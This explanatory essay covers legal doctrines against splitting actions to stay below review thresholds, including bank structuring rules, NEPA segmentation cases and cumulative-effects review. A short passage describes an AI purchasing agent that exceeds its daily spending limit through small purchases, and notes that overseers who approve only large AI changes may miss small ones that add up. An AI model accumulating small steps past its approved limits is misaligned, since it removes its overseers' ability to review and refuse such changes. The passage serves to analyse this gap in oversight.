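# Legal doctrines that add together steps split to stay below a threshold, and what they suggest for changes made by AI systems

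## Review thresholds and how splitting defeats them

Laws in many fields set a review threshold, a size below which an action needs no review, report or approval. In the United States, a bank must report a customer's cash transactions when they total more than $10,000 in a day, and a company must notify the antitrust authorities before it makes an acquisition above a certain value. Many countries require an environmental study for large building projects but not for most small ones. Rules like these give people a reason to divide a large action into steps that are each below the threshold, so that no step triggers the review the whole would have needed. The general term for this is splitting, though British planning lawyers call it "salami-slicing" and the term in American banking law is "structuring". Courts and legislatures have responded with doctrines of aggregation, under which officials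 count several steps as one action when they apply the threshold.

### Why laws exempt small actions

Review costs something however small the thing under review. The parties have to learn the rules and fill in the forms, and an official has to read them. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?* (2004), built a simple model of exemptions on this fact. The cost of applying a rule to a transaction has a fixed part, FC, and a part that grows with the size of the transaction, at α per unit. The benefit has almost no fixed part. A pollution rule does more good at a factory with a large output than at one with a small output, and none at all at a factory that has closed. If the benefit is β per unit of size, applying the rule does more harm than good whenever FC + α × size is greater than β × size. The law should therefore exempt any transaction for which

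size < FC / (β − α)

This assumes that β is larger than α, since otherwise the rule would not be worth having for actions of any size. Suppose a review costs 1,000 per case plus 5 per unit, and prevents harm worth 30 per unit. The threshold is then 1,000 / (30 − 5), or 40. Reviewing an action of size 10 would cost 1,050 and prevent harm worth 300.

The argument holds even if the benefit of regulating a firm is not proportional to its size. Some scholars think that small firms cause more than their share of harm, which would make the benefit of regulating them larger than the model assumes. Bradford replies that the benefit still approaches zero as firm size does, while the fixed cost remains, so some firms are too small to be worth regulating. The cost of the exemption itself does weaken the case. Regulators have to police the exemption as well as the rule, firms have to find out whether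 they qualify, and some will waste effort on qualifying. These costs lower the best threshold, and if they are high enough, the best policy is to exempt nobody.

Kaplow (2017) argues in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm because harmful activity moves toward places where the rule does not apply. In Kaplow's model, a rise in compliance costs does not necessarily justify a higher threshold, although governments usually cite those costs as the reason for having a threshold.

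### An action of 100 under a threshold of 40

If the threshold is still 40, an action of size 100 goes to review when it is done all at once. Splitting it into three steps of 35, 35 and 30 avoids review, because each step is below 40, but produces the same result and the same harm.

Lowering the threshold to 30 would catch every step, but on the figures above, three separate reviews would cost 3,500 (three times the fixed 1,000, plus 5 for each of the 100 units) and prevent harm worth only 3,000. A single review of the whole would cost 1,500 and prevent the same harm. Because the steps are worth reviewing together but not separately, a sensible rule needs some way to add them together.

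This difficulty is general in law. Fennell (2019), in *Slices and Lumps*, observes that courts turn messy facts that lie along a continuum into all-or-nothing outcomes, which then depend heavily on what the courts add together. A momentary lapse of judgment may count as careless if a court looks at it alone, but as excusable if the court looks at a long record of care. Fennell's later article, *Sizing Up Categories*, points out that legal categories create such discontinuities on purpose, because they simplify information, and that strategic behaviour can distort the information the categories carry. "Smaller than 40" is ordinarily good evidence that an action is harmless, but it is much weaker evidence once people split their actions to fit.

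Splitting is not always unlawful. In *Regione Puglia*, decided in January 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a major exploration project that had been split into several smaller ones to fit the size limits in national law. Stangl's *'Salami Slicing' of Exploration Projects is not contrary to the Hydrocarbons Directive* explains that the Court held this did not in itself infringe the directive, which leaves member states considerable latitude. A threshold does not automatically include an aggregation rule, so somebody has to write one or a court has to find one.

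### The running total and the choices it leaves open

The simplest such rule is to add up the steps as they come and compare the sum with the threshold each time. If T is the threshold and s₁, s₂, …, sₙ are the sizes of the steps that the same actor has taken within the look-back period (the stretch of past time that counts), including the newest, then the rule is:

review step n if s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≥ T

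If the steps are 35, 35 and 30, the running totals are 35, 70 and 100. The second step takes the total past the threshold of 40, so it goes to review. A reviewer who objects can refuse the remaining 65 but may have no power to undo the first 35, which is already done.

Applying the formula takes judgment, because someone must first decide what to measure. Bradford advises measuring whatever makes review more beneficial as it increases, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or dollars raised for a securities offering, and using a proxy where that is hard to observe. A bad choice can exempt the cases that matter. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice rules on criteria that determine requirement to assess* reports on a developer who planned a hotel, swimming pool and ice rink of 89,000 square metres in the historic centre of Vienna. Austrian law required an environmental assessment of such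 projects only above 15 hectares of land and 150,000 square metres of floor space, and this one stood on 1.55 hectares. The Court of Justice found the Austrian rule incompatible with EU law. Adding up hectares would not have helped, because much of the possible harm came from the building's location.

A threshold rule also has to specify whose steps are added together. The US rule on cash transactions, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of" the same person, and it counts all the bank's domestic branches together. A customer therefore can't avoid the threshold by sending three friends to three branches if the bank knows whose money it is. The rule is harder to apply to companies. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation*, guidance from the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, addresses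 businesses with a common owner. An earlier ruling had concerned a person who owned three incorporated businesses, each with its own tax number and accounts, but handled their money as if they were one business, regularly paying the expenses of one from the account of another.

The look-back period for cash is a single business day. Under the official US government text in GPO (2013), a deposit made at night or over a weekend counts toward the next business day. This closes a small gap but leaves a larger one, because deposits made on Monday and Tuesday are still counted separately. Any finite period has a gap of this kind. With a look-back period of 30 days, someone who takes the steps of 35, 35 and 30 at intervals of 31 days never has a running total above 35. An unlimited period has a different problem, because someone who takes one harmless step of size 1 each week will reach the threshold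 of 40 in the fortieth week and trigger a review with nothing in particular to examine.

The last factor is the baseline, the earlier state against which a change is measured. Suppose a factory grows from 100 units of capacity to 135, then 170, then 200. Measured against the original factory, the increases are 35, 70 and 100 units. If the baseline instead moves up with every step, they are 35, 35 and 30, and there is no running total.

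In Colombia, for example, government bodies must hold an open tender for many contracts above a threshold, but the law lets them enlarge a contract by up to half its initial value after they award it. The threshold applies only to the initial value. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, estimate that 46.2% of the contracts that buyers had manoeuvred to just below the tender threshold ended up above it. Enlargement is common among Colombian contracts, so some of this may not be evasion, but the manoeuvred contracts grew more often than ordinary contracts of the same value, by about ten percentage points.

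### Four answers in law

The law has four answers to splitting. One is to keep a running total, and the best example is the US rules on merger notification. According to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026), this year's threshold is $133.9 million, and it applies to the total holdings that result from a deal. An investor who already has $100 million of a company's shares and buys another $40 million is over the threshold, regardless of why they bought in two steps.

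Another answer is to ask whether the steps belong together, for instance because one would be useless without the other. This link test is clearest in tax law, where American courts may combine formally separate steps into a single transaction if that better reflects the economic reality. In planning law, Local Government Lawyer's *When two become one* describes how British courts treat several projects as one when they are really integral parts of "an inevitably more substantial development". A link test needs no fixed look-back period, but someone must judge how the steps are related, which leaves room for disagreement that adding them up does not.

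The law can also forbid splitting when people do it to evade a rule. The clearest example is the American offence of structuring cash transactions. The definition in *31 CFR 1010.100(xx)* covers transactions in any amount, at any number of banks and on any number of days, so long as the purpose is to evade the reporting requirement. A customer who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday stays below the threshold for a single day's total, but may still commit the offence if that was the purpose. An avoidance rule is milder, because it need not punish anybody. It disregards the arrangement and applies the duty to the substance of what happened.

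Finally, a reviewer can assess the cumulative effect of several actions whether or not they form one plan, as environmental review does. Collar and Sismey-Durrant's *Environmental impact assessment recent caselaw on the project and cumulative assessment* concludes from recent British cases that an authority can assess the combined effect of works that do not form a single project. This is generally narrower than merging the projects, because two developments that count as one may need a full assessment that neither would have needed alone, while the effects of a separate development are only a consideration in judging the other.

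### Doing less, packaging and drift

Splitting is easy to confuse with actually doing less, which also keeps a firm below a threshold but calls for quite different treatment. French firms face much heavier regulation once they have 50 employees, and a great many have exactly 49. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (2012) estimates that the burden is equivalent to a one-off cost of about a year of an average employee's salary plus a very small payroll tax. A firm that stops hiring at 49 isn't splitting, because adding up its steps still gives 49. It would be splitting if it set up a second company to employ the next 49 people. Doing less may even be welcome, since Kaplow shows that where output causes harm, the incentive for firms to shrink below a threshold can be too weak as well as too strong.

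For this reason, a cluster of cases just below a threshold is poor evidence of splitting. In the Colombian data, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño count 49,631 more purchases just below the limit for the simplest procedure than a smooth distribution would put there. The limit causes the cluster, which moves with it every January when the minimum wage changes. To measure splitting, they looked for "siblings" of each small purchase, meaning others by the same public body, in the same product family, within 45 days. Purchases close to the limit were no more likely to have a sibling than purchases far below it. They were slightly more likely to have one that went to the same supplier, by 0.6 percentage points on a base of 2%. The splitting they detected explained little of the cluster, but the true share could be higher, because the search would miss a buyer who waited two months between purchases.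 Some of the cluster seems to consist of purchases that would otherwise have fallen a little above the limit, which a buyer can bring under it by reducing the order or just the estimate.

Packaging is the opposite of splitting. Someone joins unrelated measures so that they pass or fail together, as when legislators attach an unpopular provision to a bill that nobody wants to vote down. Fennell counts the bundling of legislation among the disputes in which the power to join or separate things can change the result dramatically. The remedy is to let people decide on each part separately. Aggregation doesn't help because the problem is that the parts are already together.

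Drift is the hardest of the three to tell from splitting, because the same steps can occur without a plan. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that buys office supplies. It needs approval for any purchase above $100 and may spend no more than $250 in a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the single-purchase limit, and exceeds the daily limit by $20 without anyone trying to evade the rules. In another of their examples, an insurer must refer any customer with past losses above $250,000 to a manager. The check runs when the file contains losses of $210,000. A later document adds $75,000, but nothing triggers a second check. Kurady and colleagues argue that more accurate checks on single steps cannot solve such cases, because no single step contains the fact that matters.

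A ban on evasion does not cover drift, because there is no purpose to prove. A test that requires the steps to be linked may also fail if they are related only by their sum. A running total and an assessment of cumulative effects work equally well whether or not anyone planned the steps.

The same gap can exist wherever people supervise an AI system by approving its larger changes. They may be able to veto every large change but never hear about the small ones, which can add up to a change they would have refused.

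## When several projects count as one in environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the main American law on environmental review, has a threshold that is not numerical. In force since 1970, it requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before taking a major action that will significantly affect the environment. This covers the roads and dams that agencies build and the pipelines and railways they license. An agency that is unsure whether the effects will be significant first writes a shorter study, called an environmental assessment. If the agency concludes that the effects will not be significant, it issues a finding of no significant impact and goes ahead without the full statement.

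NEPA is purely procedural, so an agency that has properly studied a harmful project may still approve it. Splitting the project, which American lawyers call segmentation, can let the agency avoid the full environmental impact statement, including its comparison of the project with other ways of meeting the same need. For example, a highway department that wants forty miles of road through a forest could propose four roads of ten miles each, and find each time that ten miles of road does no significant harm.

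A running total of environmental effects would be hard to keep, because there is no common unit for a drained wetland, a noisier valley and a road through wolf habitat. The courts instead developed tests for whether projects are linked.

### How the link tests work

The best-known test, independent utility, comes from disputes over highways. *Thomas v. Peterson* (Hapke, 1985), a government lawyer's article on the case of that name, describes how it began. Iowa had a twenty-year plan for nearly 2,000 miles of road and sought federal money for seven of them. Opponents wanted a study of the whole plan. The appeals court thought that studying anything so tentative would cost a great deal and produce little useful information, but that studying one short stretch would leave out the plan's combined effect and rule out alternatives to it. As a compromise, it allowed a separate study for any segment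 that would be useful even if the state never built the rest. It found that the 14-mile stretch chosen by the trial court failed this test, and sent the case back.

The same issue arises when a dam or power plant is built in phases. In the Teton Basin Project case, the government planned to build a dam and allocate half of the reservoir's water in the first phase, then allocate the other half in the second. The court allowed a separate study of the first phase because that phase was feasible whether or not the second ever began. The two phases would have needed a single study if starting the first without the second had been "irrational, or at least unwise."

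The test of logical end points ("logical termini") concerns where a project stops. A road that joins two towns has obvious ends. If a road stops in the middle of a forest, somebody probably intends to continue it. The test works badly in cities. When Maryland widened sixteen miles of an interstate highway near Washington, so much of the traffic began or ended elsewhere that no end point was more natural than another. The judges also pointed out that every road in a network brings traffic to the others. If this kind of mutual benefit were enough to make projects count as one, no road would ever have independent utility.

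Courts also ask whether the first step would rule out alternatives to the later ones. In the 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission planned to study the main parts of its breeder-reactor programme only one at a time. A court ordered it to study the whole programme, reasoning that the first investments were so large that the commission could not afterwards make an unbiased decision about the rest. Under this test, steps can count as one project even if they don't physically depend on each other, as long as taking one makes it much harder to refuse the next.

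In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, an office in the White House, wrote much of this case law into regulations that required all federal agencies to study "connected actions" together. Actions were connected if one automatically triggered another, if one could not or would not proceed unless another happened earlier or at the same time, or if they were interdependent parts of a larger action that justified them.

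The tests can give different answers on the same facts. Hapke observed that judges who wanted a broad study tended to write about irreversible commitments, while judges who were content with a narrow one tended to find independent utility. The tests also don't depend on why somebody divided a project. Hapke mentions a New Jersey developer who split a wetlands project in two to avoid an impact statement. The court ignored the 1978 regulations, applied older law, and upheld the finding that the first half would do no significant harm.

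### Thomas v. Peterson: a road and its timber sales

*Thomas v. Peterson* was the first appeals-court ruling to interpret the connected-actions regulation. According to the court's opinion (Sneed, 1985), the US Forest Service wanted to open the Jersey Jack area, a roadless part of the Nezperce National Forest in Idaho, to logging. In February 1981 it decided to build a gravel road there, after an assessment that considered only the road. In November 1981 and June 1982 it approved two timber sales that would use the road, and it assessed a third before the case reached court. It assessed each sale separately and each time made a finding of no significant impact, so it never wrote an impact statement on the road and the logging together.

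The trial judge sided with the Forest Service. He held that the agency had decided only to build a forest road, and that a study of future timber sales would have been speculation. The appeals court reversed him because the sales could not go ahead without the road and the Forest Service would not have built the road without the prospect of sales. The evidence came from the agency's own files, where it gave access to timber as the reason for the road in its assessment and counted timber as the only significant benefit in its cost-benefit analysis. AASHTO's *Thomas v. Peterson*, a case summary from the association of state highway officials, quotes a letter in which the regional forester wrote that sales in the near future would depend on early completion of parts of the road.

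The court rejected the objection that the sales were too speculative to study, because they had been certain enough to justify building the road. An agency that counts the benefits of a later step can't ignore its harms on the grounds that the step is uncertain.

The judges also explained why studying the sales after the road was finished would be too late. Suppose the road costs 10, the timber is worth 8, and the logging does environmental harm worth 3. Together the road and the sales lose 5 (8 − 10 − 3), and a sensible agency would refuse them. Once the road is built, its cost can't be recovered, and the sales on their own gain 5 (8 − 3). The same agency with the same values would now approve them. The plaintiffs in *Thomas* alleged that the road would cost more than the timber was worth, but the court held that forest-management law did not forbid this. In such a case, splitting changes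 the decision even if the agency studies every step honestly, because it doesn't study the sales until the road is built.

### Delaware Riverkeeper: one pipeline in four projects

Unlike the steps in *Thomas*, those in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Edwards, 2014) were all of the same kind, and the company said it had not planned them as a series. A pipeline called the 300 Line carries gas from western Pennsylvania to New Jersey, and its eastern leg consisted almost entirely of 24-inch pipe. Between 2010 and 2013 the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company laid 30-inch pipe alongside the whole leg, nearly 200 miles, in four projects. One laid about 130 miles in eight sections, leaving seven gaps, and the other three filled the gaps with 6.8, 40 and 7.9 miles of pipe.

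The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses interstate gas pipelines, reviewed the four projects separately. FERC found that the 40-mile project would have no significant impact. It left the other three out of that assessment, although during the review one was under construction and the applications for the other two were pending. Environmental groups sued. By their figures, the 40-mile project cleared 265 acres of forest, and the four together permanently removed 628 acres.

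FERC argued that each project had independent utility because gas shippers had signed contracts for the capacity it added. The court was not persuaded, because FERC required companies to find customers before it approved any expansion, so a project of any length would have come with contracts. Nor was any shipper a customer of the 40-mile project in particular, since all the gas flowed through all the sections. The projects were also financially connected. The company had told FERC that the earlier, expensive project was what made the later one cheap, and the capacity figures support this. The first 130 miles of new pipe added 350,000 dekatherms a day (a dekatherm is about 1,000 cubic feet of gas), while the next 40 miles, with some extra compression, added 636,000, or roughly six times as much per mile.

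FERC argued that no end point along the pipeline was more logical than another. Edwards replied that by this reasoning FERC could have approved the pipeline in one-foot sections. The Maryland highway case did not help FERC, because the eastern leg has no junctions, so everything that enters at one end comes out at the other.

The court gave particular weight to timing. It said that if the first project had gone into service ten years before the others, that would have supported treating them as independent. The link test thus has something like a look-back period, with no fixed length. The company claimed it had not known at the outset that it would end up rebuilding the entire leg. Edwards accepted that this might be true but thought it irrelevant, because FERC could see the whole pattern by the time it reviewed the 40-mile project. A link test can therefore catch drift as well as deliberate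 splitting, as long as the steps depend on one another and someone reviews the earlier steps when a later one arrives.

Judge Brown agreed that FERC had to redo its work, but disagreed with the ruling on segmentation. Several of the projects were already complete, so the ruling's only practical effect would be a better study of their combined effects, which the court was already ordering on a separate ground. She would have stayed out of what she called "the murky waters of backwards-looking segmentation review". She also thought the objection had come late, although the groups had complained of segmentation in November 2010, before the company filed its formal application. Judge Silberman joined the main opinion because of its emphasis on timing, but agreed with her that combined effects were the stronger ground.

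Brown was right about the remedy, because no court can return the choice to an agency once the pipe is in the ground. But applying her approach in other cases would make companies safer if they built quickly than if they waited, since courts would stop asking about segmentation once construction was finished. A study of combined effects also takes the division into projects as given, so it omits the comparison of alternatives for the whole leg that a review of all four projects as one action would have required.

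### Seven County and the "manageable line"

The judges in *Delaware Riverkeeper* examined the pipeline themselves and rejected the agency's account of it. In May 2025, the Supreme Court told lower courts to do much less independent review of this kind in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned a railway of about 85 miles that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal board that approves railways had written an impact statement but had not studied in detail the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. An appeals court held that it should have.

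All eight justices who took part sided with the board. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, explains how their reasons differed. Three would have ruled only that the board had no power to reject a railway because of what it would carry, so studying the effects of the oil could not have changed its decision. The other five held more broadly that an agency may draw a "manageable line" around the project in front of it, and that courts must accept the line if it is reasonable. An agency does not have to study another project just because that project would never have happened without this one.

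The case was about the effects of other people's oil wells and refineries, and the law on truly separate projects developed separately. But the ruling also matters for segmentation, because someone has to decide whether two projects are separate. The opinion, as quoted by the law firm Van Ness Feldman, leaves agencies to decide "where to draw the line", including whether to analyse projects separate in time or place.

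The majority recognised a grey area. JD Supra quotes its example, a housing development built next door to a ski resort at the same time. The majority said that even then, courts must defer to an agency that draws a reasonable line, but it did not explain what would make a line unreasonable when projects are this close. An agency that studied a ski resort without its chairlifts would presumably lose, but the opinion gives little guidance on cases that fall between that one and the housing development.

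### Gas Transmission Northwest: maintenance first, expansion second

Five months later, a harder case than the chairlift one came before the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. *Gas Transmission Northwest, L.L.C. versus Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Stewart, 2025) concerns a company whose pipeline brings Canadian gas to Washington, Oregon and California. Compressors along the route raise the gas pressure, so more powerful compressors let the same pipe carry more gas.

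In November 2019 the company told investors about a project to increase the pipeline's capacity, partly by replacing compressors with larger models. Replacement and reliability work would make up more than three-quarters of the cost. Four months later it notified FERC that it would replace three compressors from the early 1970s because they might become unreliable. A FERC rule automatically authorises replacements on the same site with substantially the same capacity as the old equipment, and generally exempts them from environmental review. The new compressors were more powerful, but the company promised to install controls that would limit them to the old level. FERC confirmed each replacement in a one-page report.

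The new compressors went into service in October and November 2021. That October, the company also applied for permission to expand capacity at the same three stations. The expansion involved some further construction and a software change to remove the limits on the compressors. The company put the cost of the expansion at $75.1 million, leaving out the $251 million it had already spent on the replacements. FERC wrote a full impact statement for the expansion but treated the replacements as separate.

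The company's own description of the work to investors supports counting all this as one action. The expansion also needed the larger compressors, which fits the part of the connected-actions definition about steps that cannot proceed unless others happen first, and FERC accepted that the two were interdependent. The order of events also removed the option of a smaller compressor, which could have met nearly all the needs of existing customers with about 1,600 horsepower more than the old units. The company chose machines with about 6,000 more. By the time anyone wrote an impact statement, those machines were in place and the remaining question was whether to let them run at higher power. That was hard to refuse once they had been paid for, as with the road in *Thomas*.

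There is also a good argument for treating the replacement and the expansion as two actions. The old compressors were nearly fifty years old and served existing customers, so the company had reason to replace them even if it never expanded. In *Thomas*, by contrast, the Forest Service had no use for the road without the timber. The company said the model it chose was the nearest reliable size. The work took place on sites that FERC had already reviewed when it first approved the pipeline, and changing a machine inside a fenced station disturbs little. FERC also reviewed the expansion, including its effects on air quality, noise and climate, among much else. If every replacement had to wait for a study of whatever its owner might do with it later, pipeline companies would keep old and less reliable machines for longer.

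The court ruled for FERC in October 2025 without deciding which argument was better. Stewart wrote that, after *Seven County*, the question was whether FERC had drawn a reasonable and manageable line, and that FERC had done so by following its long-standing exemption for replacements. *Delaware Riverkeeper* was decided by looking at how projects depend on each other and overlap in time, a method the opinion treats as one the Supreme Court has since warned against. When the objectors pointed out that FERC admitted the projects were interdependent, the court answered "True enough," but interdependence no longer settled the matter.

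The court also declined to consider whether FERC should have approved the replacements as maintenance, saying that anyone who objected should have challenged the earlier approval directly. But when FERC gave that approval, the company had not yet applied for the expansion, and an objector would have had little to rely on except the announcement to investors. FERC had similarly argued in *Delaware Riverkeeper* that the groups should have raised their concerns during the review of the first project, and the judges there said the argument rang hollow.

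The evidence suggests that the replacements belonged partly to the expansion, though both sides argued as if they had to belong to it wholly or not at all. Replacing worn-out compressors had independent utility, but the last 4,400 or so of the extra horsepower probably did not, unless the smaller model was unsuitable for some reason the company had yet to give. FERC and the court came close to this view when they considered who should pay. FERC refused to presume that existing customers should pay for the expansion, partly because the new customers would use some of the replacement machines' power. The court upheld that refusal and noted that the company had acquired far more capacity than it needed to replace the old units. FERC could have applied the same reasoning to the environmental review by treating capacity up to the old level as maintenance and the excess as the first step of the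 expansion.

### The law since Seven County

Challengers have had little success with segmentation claims lately. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, covers 32 federal appeals court decisions from 2025. Four involved a claim that an agency had left out connected actions, and the agency won all four. These wins are only limited evidence about the effect of the Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County*. The paper does not list one of the four, on a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, among the rulings that came after that decision. In two others, FERC had no authority over the facility that the challengers wanted it to include. *Gas Transmission Northwest* is the only one of the four in which the same agency had clearly approved both steps and the court relied on the new deference to treat them as separate.

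A 2026 ruling supports the same conclusion. The Ninth Circuit, which decided *Thomas*, allowed the Forest Service to study a mine in Arizona without also studying a separate housing development, according to O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, lawyers at Latham & Watkins who reviewed the first year after *Seven County*.

The Council on Environmental Quality also withdrew all its NEPA regulations, including the definition of connected actions, through an interim rule that took effect in April 2025 and a final rule in January 2026. The Fifth Circuit applied the definition in *Gas Transmission Northwest* only because no party had raised the withdrawal. Each agency now relies on its own procedures. The rule against segmentation probably survives in some form, because judges derived the independent utility test from the statute years before the regulations existed. Congress could restore a common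 definition. It wrote some of the council's procedures into the statute in 2023, and the Congressional Research Service lists adding more of them as an option.

California has a stricter rule. Its environmental law, which binds state and local agencies, defines a project as "the whole of an action". In *Laurel Heights* (1988), the University of California was moving research laboratories into a building in San Francisco where it could at first use less than a third of the space, and it studied only that part. The state's Supreme Court held that a review must cover a future expansion if the expansion is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the first step and is likely to change the project's scope or its environmental effects. Under this test, a company that had told investors about an expansion before it installed the compressors would find it hard to call the expansion unforeseeable.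 Projects that can go ahead independently may still have separate reviews. California judges generally treat improper splitting as a question of law and decide it themselves, whereas federal judges now defer to the agency.

### Whether the rule mainly causes delay

Developers object that claims like these do little except delay useful building. Dobkin (2025) writes that litigation has widened environmental reviews over the years, making them slower and more expensive, and has raised the question of whether NEPA has changed from a disclosure law into a way to block projects. The Supreme Court was plainly sympathetic, remarking that Congress did not design the act for judges to "hamstring new infrastructure and construction projects" (quoted by the law firm Spencer Fane). In a Bloomberg Law article, lawyers who have represented mining interests blame NEPA reviews and litigation for a 17-year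 delay at a gold mine in Alaska.

The costs are real, but this evidence concerns NEPA as a whole, and segmentation came up in only four of the 32 appeals in 2025. Segmentation claims didn't stop construction in either pipeline case. Several of the Tennessee Gas projects were complete before the court ruled, and the northwestern expansion was fully in operation. The northwestern company put its losses from postponed construction at $1.3 million a month, but it attributed them to FERC's decision about rates. In the three 2025 appeals where the remedy was in dispute, the courts left the approvals in place. But a claim that fails can still cause delay, and if segmentation claims now nearly always fail, any delay they cause achieves very little.

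Reviewing steps together can also waste time even when nobody sues, because an early step that is useful by itself has to wait until somebody has designed the later ones. The Iowa court worried about this delay when it refused to require a study of 2,000 miles of tentative road. Its solution was independent utility, which lets a useful segment go ahead alone. A joint study causes the least delay when the steps depend most on each other. The Forest Service was planning its road and its timber sales at the same time, so it already had most of the information that a single study at the start would have needed.

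## When separate projects add up to a large effect

The independent utility test lets a project go ahead alone if it would be useful without the others, but many such projects can do serious harm together. Suppose seven factories open along a river over twenty years, each with its own owner and each discharging 15 units of waste a year. The fish die once the total exceeds 100, and the seventh factory raises it from 90 to 105. A link test would not treat the factories as one project, because none of them needs the others. A ban on evasion would not apply either, because nobody split anything to avoid review. Lawyers call the combined effect of several actions their cumulative effect, whoever takes the actions and whether or not they form a plan.

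Reviewers do not merge the seven factories into one action, as they would the segments of a single road. There are still seven reviews, but whoever reviews the newest factory has to take the waste from the others into account. If H(w) is the harm done by w units of waste, the effect of the newest factory is:

H(existing waste + 15) − H(existing waste)

If harm grew in exact proportion to waste, each factory would add the same amount of harm. A reviewer who ignored the other factories would still assess each one correctly, though nobody would look at the total. With a breaking point at 100, the first six factories add almost no harm, but adding the seventh leaves the river without fish. A reviewer who assumes a clean river will then be wrong about the seventh factory as well as the total.

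### Kahn's railway

The economist Alfred Kahn described the general mechanism in a 1966 essay, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. *A Closed Road*, a 2016 post on the blog Futility Closet, recounts that the train was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The railway did not earn enough to keep the service running and ended it in May 1959, which dismayed the commuters.

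No single car journey had a real effect on the railway's survival, so it would have made little sense to take the train just to save it. But the company had to make one all-or-nothing decision based on the sum of those journeys. Consumers in this position are never asked about the combined result. If a hundred of them each choose x, Kahn wrote, and the market responds with a large change X, "it is not necessarily true that those same consumers would have voted" for X.

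Kahn proposed checking whether the closure was a mistake by asking each resident how much they would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the line open, and comparing that with what they spent on fares. He thought the pledges would have been larger, but his only evidence was introspection, and even generous pledges might not have covered the railway's costs. The example is therefore more useful as an explanation of how such a failure can happen than as evidence that one did.

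In 1982 the ecologist William Odum applied the argument to the environment. Almost half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970, through hundreds of separate decisions to convert small tracts to other uses. Nobody had decided to destroy half the marshes, and Odum thought the public might well have voted to keep them. The marshes are in one way a worse case than the railway, because a landowner who drains a few acres passes most of the harm on to other people, whereas the travellers lost something they had used themselves.

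### The American duty to count other projects

A cumulative-effects rule tries to make someone consider Kahn's large question, whether to accept the combined result of many small decisions, each time one of those decisions comes up. The US Supreme Court adopted a limited version of such a rule in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). Environmental groups wanted the Interior Department to write an environmental impact statement on coal development throughout the Northern Great Plains, which cover parts of four states. The Court refused to require one because the National Environmental Policy Act requires a statement only for a proposal, and the department had proposed individual projects but no plan for the region. But the Court added that when several proposals with a combined effect on a region are pending before an agency at the same time, the agency must consider them together.

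This left out projects that nobody had yet formally proposed. The Court expected later reviews to cover them, since by the time an agency studied a later mine, the condition of the land would already reflect the earlier ones. For the river, that means the problem would not show up until the seventh review.

The 1978 regulations went further. *After Cumulative Effects* (Paterson, 2026) quotes their definition of a cumulative effect, which required an agency to add the effects of its own action to those of earlier, current and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever took them. An agency reviewing a mine therefore had to count a state highway and a private housing estate if they affected the same valley. The regulations also allowed a cumulative effect to make a project significant, so a small project could need a full impact statement because of the effects of other projects. The council that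 wrote the definition repealed it in 2020 and restored it in 2022.

*North Cascades Conservation Council v. United States Forest Service* (Gould, 2025) concerned a plan to thin trees and burn undergrowth in a national forest in Washington State, partly to reduce the risk of severe wildfires. The Forest Service's draft assessment, published in October 2020, covered 77,037 acres. In August 2021 a fire burned part of the area, and the Forest Service cut the project, called Twisp, by 69%. It made the roughly 50,000 acres it had removed, most of which had not burned, into a separate proposal called Midnight. The final assessment of Twisp did not discuss the effects of Midnight, and the Forest Service concluded that Twisp would have no significant impact.

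The Ninth Circuit held in early May 2025 that this was not enough, because Midnight was reasonably foreseeable. A month before the final assessment, an official had written in an email that it was "likely that Midnight will be developed as a project", and the draft had already analysed the treatments planned there. The Forest Service pointed to an older case in which the same court had let it leave out a timber sale called Meteor, although Meteor and the sale under review both came from one abandoned plan. But Meteor had been at such an early stage that nobody knew its size or what treatments it would involve, so the agency had no way to estimate its effects and add them to the total. The agency could estimate Midnight's effects, and Gould wrote that it could not put the work off to a later review.

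The challengers might also have argued that Twisp and Midnight were one project, since they had the same owner and a common origin. Winning that argument would have given them a single review of the whole area, with alternatives for all of it. Instead, the court left the two projects separate. It required the Forest Service to redo its analysis of Twisp with Midnight included, then decide again whether to write a full impact statement. The court did not say whether the combined effects were significant.

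### What remains of the duty since 2025

The legal basis for such rulings is now much weaker. The White House council removed the regulatory definition when it withdrew its NEPA regulations in April 2025, and in late May the Supreme Court said in *Seven County* that agencies need not evaluate the effects of separate projects. According to Paterson, the council also pointed out in a memorandum to agencies that the relevant section of the statute does not contain the words "cumulative effects". Behimer and Courchesne explain in *NEPA Without CEQ* that agencies must still follow the statute, the case law and any binding rules of their own that they have kept. Some agencies, however, have rescinded their own rules too.

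Two rulings from the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suggest how much the law has changed. Before *Seven County*, the court ruled against the Forest Service for failing to address the cumulative effect of grazing allotments on neighbouring herds, an effect that the agency's own assessment had mentioned. Danko and colleagues report that after *Seven County*, the court used the Supreme Court's words about separate projects to reject a complaint that the Bureau of Land Management had ignored a possible increase in grazing when it planned to remove wild horses. The facts of the two cases differed, so the change in the law may not fully explain the different outcomes.

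Paterson argues that whether an agency must study an effect used to depend on whether the effect was foreseeable, and now depends on whether the agency regulates the activity that causes it. In 2018 a federal court ordered the State Department to study the greenhouse gases from the Keystone XL oil pipeline together with those from another pipeline. Paterson believes a court could no longer order this, and expects agencies to divide up effects by jurisdiction much as they once divided up projects.

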